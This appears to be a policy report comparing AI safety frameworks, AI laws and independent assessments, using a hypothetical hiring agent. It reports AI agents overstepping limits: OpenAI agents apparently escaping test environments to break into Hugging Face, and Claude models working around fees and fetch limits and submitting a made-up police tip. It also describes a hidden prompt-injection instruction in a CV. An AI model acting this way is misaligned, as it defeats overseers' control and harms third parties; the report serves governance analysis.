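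New York's act, unlike California's, gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority as broad, so the department might be able to demand more precise frameworks without new legislation. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank.

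The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties than California's law. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to protect those models from attack. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

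Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to have a framework and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. At least once a year, a company must also assess for itself whether it kept to its framework and give the office the results, including any violations. The code also calls for quick reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might qualify.

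OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

### Fairness rests on older laws

None of the frontier laws requires a developer to measure bias. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals, unlike the RAISE Act, focus on bias, discrimination or deception.

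Fairness depends mainly on discrimination law much older than these models. An American bank that refuses people loans because of their race breaks federal law whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Some discrimination laws also forbid neutral-looking rules that harm one group much more than others without a good reason. But in April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

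These laws mostly apply to the bank or employer that uses a model. They do not require Microsoft to follow the fairness goals in its Responsible AI Standard, whereas SB 53 does require it to follow a frontier framework. A Microsoft team that skipped its tests for different groups would break a company rule, but legal consequences might follow only if a customer's decisions were discriminatory or Microsoft had misled people about the tests.

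Colorado came closest to changing this. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law, SB 26-189, removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and covers only automated tools used for "consequential decisions".

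ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that Colorado also dropped yearly impact assessments, after critics said the old rules would stifle innovation. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objected that legislators had removed important safety and testing requirements.

The new law still requires companies to disclose their use of such tools, keep records and explain decisions. Developers and users also cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims onto each other by contract (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). A rejected applicant may learn more about why a tool turned them down, but the law does not require anyone to look for patterns in decisions across thousands of applicants.

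The EU's AI Act requires developers of AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for bias, manage risks and make human oversight possible. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027.

| Place | Notion that its AI law backs most strongly | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
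| California | Safety from severe harm | SB 53 in force | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Safety from severe harm | RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Colorado | Accountability | 2024 act repealed; SB 26-189 mostly applies from 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation |
| European Union | Safety from severe harm for now | Rules for powerful models in force; high-risk rules postponed | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
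| United States, federal | None; discrimination law backs fairness | No general frontier AI law | Varies |

None of these laws is mainly about security. SB 53, for example, covers the theft of unreleased weights but does not address prompt injection against an ordinary AI office assistant.

### How a promise becomes evidence of deception

A government can also use consumer protection law, which covers companies' public statements on any subject. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Even a voluntary safety promise can have legal consequences, because people may have relied on it.

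California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta wants a court order making OpenAI change how it works, which the older laws offer and SB 53's fines do not.

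In its deception claim, the complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. It says OpenAI nevertheless ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations yet. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every training run and test, which could help the state if the company had earlier promised constant oversight.

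OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It said it takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes this, saying the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's August statement that it was isolating its tests better and restricting their internet access.

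OpenAI's reply may help it argue that it behaved no worse than its rivals. The reply does not answer the deception claim, because a false assurance is still false even if every other laboratory has the same problem.

Florida's suit applies the same method to everyday safety. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint, filed on 1 June, that names OpenAI's chief executive personally. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

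The FTC is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports at the start of October that the probe was likely to escalate. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency was using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A company's published safeguards are an obvious place for investigators to start, though an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

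This gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments. An attorney general can disprove "We monitor every test" with a single log file, while Google's promise of "appropriate" oversight is much safer for the company. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to write vaguer frameworks, which would be less useful to everyone else. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but does little to prevent vague ones.

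### Proposals to go further

Some of the companies now want stricter laws. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, legal limits on AI research that runs without human direction, and mandatory reports of defined critical incidents. It also proposes giving governments the authority, prepared in advance, to restrict a developer's access to computing power if milder measures fail.

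Government testing would make the public less dependent on companies' own results. But testing a model would not check whether the company had followed its framework, and a test just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

Amodei's proposals for Anthropic would deal with more of this. He wants speed limits, auditing and embedded evaluators, and he also wants the law to require risk assessments and testing and to slow frontier AI development as a whole. An embedded evaluator could notice a skipped test while there was still time to run it. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

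Anthropic supported SB 53 while legislators were considering it, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

The Trump administration objects to separate state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, so that companies face one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of 50 conflicting ones. Conflicting rules are a reasonable worry in general, but this is a weak objection to the frontier laws of California and New York, since New York amended its act to match California's more closely. Congress could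 also settle the matter, but a comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support had not passed when Bonta sued.

The American Enterprise Institute takes a position between these camps. Its report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against audits, since an auditor can check a company against whatever commitments its current framework contains.

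California may act before Congress does. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Attorney General Bonta was backing a bill to slow AI development. On 7 December, legislators introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which could limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and how fast their models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses both bills but writes that a year ago he would have rejected one like SB 27, fearing that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

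## One hiring agent tested against the frameworks

Suppose a logistics company has 400 applicants for 20 jobs as warehouse supervisors. It uses an agent that reads the applications, ranks the candidates, invites the top 40 to an interview and writes to reject the rest. The agent and its figures are hypothetical. Six things go wrong:

1. An applicant hides the words "rank this person first" in their CV, in white text on a white page.
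2. The agent credits an applicant with a forklift licence they never claimed to have.
3. It ranks applicants over 50 lower than younger ones.
4. It tells one applicant about another's medical condition.
5. An official register charges a fee to check licences. The agent has no budget for this, so it finds a way round the fee.
6. Someone steals the model behind the agent, or uses it to help make a weapon.

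Microsoft's Standard and Google's principles each bind only the company that wrote them, so the table shows how each would apply if that company had built the agent. It shows how the frontier safety framework would apply if the agent ran on one of Anthropic's most capable models.

| Failure | Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, 2022 | Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | Google's AI Principles, 2025 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
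|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Pointer to the Security Policy (PS2) | Advice on prompt injection | General value | Nothing |
| Invented licence | Numbered requirements (A3, RS1, RS2, T1) | Advice, if the agent acts on the mistake | General value | Nothing |
| Lower ranking for one group | Numbered requirements (F2) | Nothing | Value: avoid unfair bias | Nothing |
| Leaked personal data | Pointer to the Privacy Standard (PS1) | Advice on sensitive data | General value | Nothing |
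| Way round a restriction | General numbered requirements (A5, RS2) | Advice on rogue actions | Value: human oversight | Reports on models' tendencies; a threshold only for catastrophic sabotage |
| Theft or weapons | Pointer to the Security Policy for theft; nothing specific on weapons | Advice on theft; nothing on weapons | General value | Thresholds with planned safeguards |

The "general value" is Google's promise of testing, monitoring and safeguards to reduce harmful outcomes. It is somewhat relevant to every row, but an engineer could not use it to decide what to do about any of them.

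### Where Microsoft and Google differ

For the hidden instruction and the leak, SAIF is much more useful than Microsoft's references to other policies. Google advises developers to separate an agent's instructions from the material it reads, often by marking them with special tokens. Since this can fail, what the agent is allowed to do also matters. An agent that can send job offers might hire the applicant who hid the instruction, while one that can only reorder a list would just get them an interview.

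Google also warns that an agent's memory can become a risk if the developer does not properly separate different users' data. Separating it would not prevent this leak, because the agent's user is the recruiter, not the applicants, and she is allowed to see every file. The advice that an agent should share only information that suits the task is more relevant, since a medical condition in someone else's letter clearly doesn't suit it.

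Microsoft's Standard is the more useful of the two for the invented licence. It requires the team to consider separate limits for false positives, such as an invented licence, and false negatives, such as a real licence the agent overlooks. A false positive could put an untrained person in charge of forklifts, while a false negative deprives a qualified person of an interview.

Goal T1, on transparency, also applies because the agent informs decisions about people. The team must design the system so that the recruiter and the applicants can interpret its relevant behaviour, and then test whether they can. An applicant the company rejected for lacking a licence should therefore be able to make some sense of the result, although T1 gives them no right to appeal.

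Google's advice would apply to the licence error only if the agent acted on it. SAIF includes mistakes in reasoning among the causes of rogue actions, so inviting the unlicensed applicant would count as one, but a wrong entry in a list that the recruiter reads probably would not.

F2 covers employment, so it applies directly to the lower ranking. Suppose the team allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between invitation rates, and 300 of the applicants are under 50 and 100 are over 50.

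| People invited | Under 50 | Over 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 36 (12%) | 4 (4%) | 8 points |
| Top 200 | 153 (51%) | 47 (47%) | 4 points |

Both rows come from the same ranking, which fails if the company invites 40 people and passes if it invites 200. The team that built the agent may not know how many the company will invite.

Whether the frameworks cover the sixth failure depends more on the model than on the product. If the agent ran on a small, cheap model, Anthropic's thresholds might not apply at all. If it ran on a very capable one, Anthropic's filters should still apply when a stranger got the hiring agent to discuss pathogens. Anthropic also recommends that developers at its lower weapons threshold guard against at least opportunistic theft, for example through central control of third-party applications and software updates.

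### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Something very like the fifth failure has already happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
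- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using URL-shortening services to get round limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

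Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip seems different because Claude may not have broken any explicit rule by sending the form, although it made up the contents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

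The logistics company could easily leave a similar gap. It might bar the agent from making job offers but forget to bar it from contacting an applicant's current boss.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gave less detail than usual. The spam marking, which was not Anthropic's doing, also limited the harm in the police case.

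Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

The incidents do not meet any of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The nearest one, on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers models whose sabotage could plausibly make a global catastrophe much more likely, in a way that nobody could undo. A false tip falls far short of that. Anthropic published its account as a report separate from the system cards it issues with new models and the Risk Reports its policy requires.

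The incidents are still relevant to the policy, because Anthropic promises to describe its models' propensities and its own monitoring in Risk Reports. One of the main claims in its August report was that expected harm from known misalignment was low. The October cases may be consistent with this claim, but the police did not hear about the tip for 81 days, which suggests a problem with the monitoring.

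SAIF fits the incidents better. Google counts accidental misalignment as a rogue action, and its strict rule that users should approve any action on their behalf would probably have stopped the tip to the police. Narrow permissions might not have stopped the trick with URL shorteners, because Claude already had permission to fetch pages and used it in an unexpected way.

Microsoft's RS2 requires a team to plan for predictable failures, and since October it would be hard to call an agent dodging the register's fee unpredictable. But a team that tested only the agent's results would probably miss this failure, because an agent that dodges the fee still gives the recruiter a correct answer about the licence, and does so sooner than one that stops to ask for money.

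### Counting Microsoft's requirements

The 2022 Standard has 87 numbered requirements under 17 goals:

| Principle | Goals | Numbered requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 5 | 26 |
| Fairness | 3 | 25 |
| Reliability and safety | 3 | 22 |
| Transparency | 3 | 14 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 0 |
| Inclusiveness | 1 | 0 |

Of the 87 requirements, 51 apply to every AI system, and the other 36 depend on what a system does. All 87 could apply to the hiring agent, because it affects who gets a job, describes people, informs decisions about them and writes letters that could seem to come from a person. For the letters, goal T3 requires the team to make sure applicants know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. But none of the 87 requirements specifically covers instructions hidden in a CV.

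The zero means only that Microsoft put its security rules in another policy, which could be longer than the whole Standard. It doesn't show that Microsoft takes fairness seriously and ignores security.

The count also depends on how Microsoft divided up the text. F1 and F2 have nine requirements each, often in nearly the same words. If Microsoft had merged them, fairness would have 16 requirements instead of 25, with much the same duties. One reliability requirement (RS2.3) covers four separate plans: for returning to an earlier version, turning features off, updating models and telling people about changes. If Microsoft had numbered each plan separately, reliability and safety would also have 25 requirements.

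The number of requirements also doesn't show what happens when a product does badly. F3, on stereotypes, has seven requirements but no target that a product could miss, while RS1.8 alone makes a team reconsider what the product is for if it cannot meet its reliability targets. One rule forbidding release whenever the gap between two age groups exceeded 5 points would be stricter than all 25 fairness requirements together.

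### Cisco's combined scheme

The hidden instruction is an attack, so it counts as a security failure, but it hurts the better applicant, who loses an interview. Some companies therefore want to handle safety and security together. One is Cisco, which makes networking equipment and sells security products. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines safety as helping to ensure that AI behaves "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values".

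Their scheme has two parts. The first classifies attacks under 19 goals an attacker might have, with 40 techniques and 112 variants. The second lists 25 kinds of harmful content, from malware to unauthorised medical advice. Joining the two lets a team test combinations, such as whether a jailbreak can make a model produce hate speech. The scheme has five variants of jailbreak, so testing each against every kind of content would take 125 tests. Separate security and safety teams that each run their own tests might miss some of these combinations.

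Four of the hiring agent's failures fit Cisco's framework well. It has entries for hidden instructions, invented facts, leaked personal data, stolen models and help with weapons.

The lower ranking fits poorly into Chang and colleagues' 25 kinds of content. Their definition of safety includes fairness, but none of the 25 kinds is unequal treatment. Hate speech is probably the closest, but an agent can rank every applicant over 50 too low without writing anything hostile.

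The trick with the register's fee is also hard to classify, because the first part of the scheme starts from an attacker's goals and this failure has no attacker. Google's category of accidental rogue actions fits it better. So even a scheme that joins safety and security can leave out fairness, as well as harm that an agent causes by pursuing its task too aggressively.

Chang and colleagues also reviewed the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. They credit the companies with practical experience and useful testing tools, but find several weaknesses:

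- Companies often tailor their guidelines to their own products, so the advice may not work elsewhere.
- They keep much of their method secret or describe it only in general terms, which limits independent checks.
- They do not share a common set of categories, so it is difficult to compare their security.
- They cover newer risks, such as several agents working together, only to a limited extent.

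The first three criticisms are fair, and the hiring agent illustrates the third. Anyone comparing Microsoft with Google would have to compare Microsoft's F2 with Google's half sentence on unfair bias, and Microsoft's pointer to an unseen policy with Google's page of advice. The fourth is somewhat unfair to Google, which had extended SAIF to agents two months earlier. The Cisco report's summary of SAIF does not mention this.

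The Cisco report also has a table rating how well different frameworks cover seven subjects, which don't include fairness. The companies' guidelines share a single column, marked "partial" for six subjects and "no" for the seventh, unified integration. This column doesn't show that Microsoft and Google are strong in different areas. Cisco did the rating itself and gave its own framework "yes" for all seven subjects.

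### When three firms share the agent

One firm might train the model, another might build the hiring agent on it, and the logistics company might only use the product. All three could follow their own documents while applicants over 50 kept losing interviews.

The model's maker does not know how the agent ranks people. The product's maker can test the ranking on sample CVs, but may not know how many people each employer invites. The logistics company, as the employer, can count its invitations but cannot retrain the model. Discrimination law mostly applies to the employer, which has the least control over how the model works.

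The frameworks do little to close this gap. F2 covers systems that "directly affect" who gets a job. If Microsoft supplied only a general-purpose model, it could argue that only the hiring agent directly affects the outcome. The firm that built the agent would have no duty under F2, because the Standard does not bind it. Microsoft would still have to document its model's limitations for firms that build on it and give guidance to a firm that controls the screens, but it would not have to check whether the firm followed that guidance.

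SAIF has roles for firms that create models and for firms that build products on them, but no separate role for an employer that buys a finished product. The product's maker can follow Google's advice by adding an approval button, even if a busy recruiter who has never heard of SAIF then approves everything without reading it.

Anthropic's response in October also counts against SAIF's view that only the firms building on a model can reduce rogue actions. Anthropic is changing how it trains Claude, which its customers could not do.

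A contract could cover much of this. The logistics company could count its invitations by age group every month and send the figures to the product's maker, which would agree to investigate any gap above 5 points. The model's maker could agree to warn both firms when it finds a new kind of misbehaviour. The product's maker is probably best placed to coordinate this because it deals with both of the others. However, a small start-up may struggle to get a large AI developer to promise such warnings.

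The applicants would not be party to that contract, and they are not customers of any of the three firms. A rejected applicant might therefore never see the gaps that F2 requires Microsoft to disclose to customers. An applicant would have to find out whose model had processed their CV before they could use the public feedback channel under RS3.

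## What independent assessments measure and find lacking

None of the main independent assessments would cover all six of the hiring agent's failures. Most concentrate on severe harm, where companies get low marks. The assessments also measure different things, so a company can do well in one and poorly in another.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

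Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, depending on how fully its text covered that criterion. Firm promises scored higher than loose ones, so "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent, which is also what Microsoft and Amazon scored. The companies did especially badly on these points:

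- Unknown risks: nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the rest scored at most 10 percent.
- Acceptable risk: every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.
- Loss of control: the median was 6 percent for measures against models that escape human control.
- Risk officer: the median was zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.
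- Outside evaluators: every company scored zero on promising not to interfere with evaluators' findings.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm shows why the marks for acceptable risk were so low. It mentions thousands of deaths but no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing that harm, or only one with a 1 in a million chance.

Stelling and colleagues also found that two companies loosened their wording during 2025. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils that could review its decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI research. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises. Neither company clearly explained these changes, whereas Anthropic published a long explanation in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

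### Why the best practices together reach only 54 percent

The researchers then imagined a company that copied the highest-scoring text on every criterion. It would borrow, for example, Amazon's detailed description of its security, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Nvidia's regular safety drills. This company would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best texts combined |
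|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting existing practices. They could also learn from smaller rivals, since 16 of the 65 top scores came from outside the five companies that SaferAI counts as leaders in capability. Governance has the most room for improvement because banks and airlines have long known how to run risk committees and audits.

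Analysis is harder. Even the best texts combined score only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody has a good method to copy. Stelling and colleagues think companies may need methods that do not exist yet, such as a way to turn a test score into an estimate of risk.

The 54 percent also depends on the criteria, which the researchers deliberately chose to be hard for young companies to meet. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore does not measure how safe it is relative to an airline. The imaginary company is also only a set of written promises, and a developer with weaker models can easily make bold ones because it may never have a model dangerous enough to test them.

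### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. It has 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, whistleblowing and information sharing. Staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, and the Institute averaged their grades.

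| Company | Overall | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
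| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The letter grades make some differences look bigger than they are. OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+, and one passage of the report gives it a C+. xAI was 0.05 points short of a D-.

Anthropic led in five domains. The reviewers thought its framework was the most detailed, and it was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how its models should behave. The reviewers marked Anthropic down for weakening its pause pledge and for its military work. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it tested for more dangers and used a wider range of outside testers, but it lost marks because its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers liked Google DeepMind's use of RAND's security levels but could not tell who had the authority to stop a release.

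Meta got credit for working out how attackers might misuse its models, but lost marks for its record on children's safety and for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, had no published framework, and the Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek and Mistral had no framework either, and reviewers found Mistral's leaders dismissive of severe risks. xAI published no tests of its models' ability to do AI research, and people had reportedly used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

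None of the nine companies had run a trial with real people to measure how much its flagship model would help them do something dangerous. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had used it widely. The Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use first, and the Hugging Face break-in soon showed that this was good advice.

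The Institute selects companies mainly by how capable their own models are, using a public leaderboard as one guide, and it did not grade Microsoft or Amazon. Its grades therefore cannot be used to judge whether Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard makes the company's products safer than its rivals'.

### What companies could show for their White House promises

Wang and colleagues studied whether companies could show that they had kept their promises to the White House. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They then searched for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

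The average was 52 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13.

The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, at 17 percent. Companies were scored on three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic showed that it had an insider threat programme.

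Good security requires some secrecy, so some of these companies may have been better protected than they looked. Others developed few models of their own and had little to protect. But at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

The highest average, 92 percent for marking AI-generated content, is also misleading because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. The seven that did averaged 84 percent.

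The published scores also seem to contain a mistake. In the text, Wang and colleagues give OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft 83 percent each and Google 80 percent. But the scores in their table add up to 24 out of 30 indicators for Anthropic (80 percent), 23 for Google (77 percent) and 22 for Microsoft (73 percent). The paper's averages match the table, so the lower figures are probably right, which would put Microsoft fourth instead of joint first.

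All these scores describe the end of 2024. Meta and Amazon published their first frontier safety frameworks weeks later, so the study is a poor guide to what companies disclose now.

### Whether the frameworks imply too much confidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, published a critique in 2025 that contains no scores. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, write for themselves and not for MIRI. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

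1. A collapsing bridge can kill only so many people, but nobody knows the upper limit of the harm from frontier AI.
2. Companies prepare for dangers they can foresee, and a new kind of system may cause harm in ways that nobody foresaw.
3. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one.
4. Safeguards against jailbreaks often fail within days of a model's release.
5. A company that goes ahead anyway is assuming that the remaining risk is small enough. None of the five frameworks estimates that risk or sets a limit on it.

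One example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because Anthropic did not yet understand the danger well enough. In the same policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat outside its tests posed a substantial risk, but it could hardly do so for a danger it said it did not understand well enough.

A model can pass a safety test and still be dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is dangerous, and its test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 80 would be safe and pass, 18 would be dangerous and fail, and 2 would be dangerous and pass. So 2 of the 82 models that passed, or about 1 in 40, would be dangerous. The company would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and a framework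 that treats a pass as proof of safety hides that decision.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimate of the total risk, how reliable their safeguards are, how often their tests miss something, and how much risk they would accept. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

The strongest objection is that these numbers would be little more than guesses, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from as there is for airline crashes. A company under commercial pressure could also choose a reassuring figure, and "0.1 percent" sounds more scientific than "unlikely" even when it is invented.

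Collman and colleagues anticipate part of this. They write that if critics attacked the numbers, that would be "to some extent, the whole point". They are right that a published guess is useful if the company shows its reasoning, because critics can then find the assumption they disagree with. But this does not help much with dangers that nobody has thought of, since a company would have almost nothing to base a number on.

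The critique is also partly out of date, because at least four of the five companies have replaced the text it covers. The OpenAI text dated from December 2023. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report provides some of what the critics want, but in words rather than numbers.

Collman and colleagues believe that artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Readers who find this too pessimistic can still accept their criticism that risk limits are missing, because such limits matter even if the worst outcome is an attack that kills 5,000 people.

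### What older industries require

Established standards call for more than most of the frameworks contain, though not always for a precise number. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI governance programme, compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, a general standard, and ISO 14971, which is for medical devices.

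Suppose a company makes a pump that delivers painkillers. Under the usual approach to medical devices, it would work out how the pump could fail, how likely each failure is and how badly it could hurt a patient. It would decide which combinations of likelihood and harm are unacceptable and add safeguards, such as an alarm. Because the safeguards can also fail, it would then assess the risk again.

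AI developers tend to skip some of these steps. They may write that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can help a novice make a weapon, without explaining why they chose that threshold or how much more likely an attack becomes when a model reaches it. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often don't even define "risk". Most also don't make clear whether the people responsible for managing risk will get enough money and staff.

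The memo suggests that companies could get around the dispute over numbers by describing their limits in words, as long as they explain why they did not use figures and how they dealt with uncertainty. For each threshold, a developer could already publish a rough range for the chance of severe harm with and without its safeguards, or explain why it cannot give one.

However, copying the old standards would not be enough. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, while some developers revise their frameworks several times a year. Ziosi and colleagues also found that the frameworks are ahead in some respects. Several include outside testing of models, which risk-management standards rarely mention, or channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk-management standards do not explicitly cover.

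### Fairness and product security

None of these assessments has an indicator devoted to fairness. Stelling and colleagues discuss no fairness criterion in their results. Wang and colleagues drew four indicators from the White House commitment that mentions bias, but none measures bias. Their closest other indicator is whether a company reports on its model's risks to society.

The Future of Life Institute comes closest to assessing fairness, because its evidence on current harms includes results from two sets of tests that partly cover it. One set includes BBQ, which tests for stereotypes. The other is TrustLLM, from 45 research institutions. The best score on both sets is 1.

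| Model | BBQ | TrustLLM, fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
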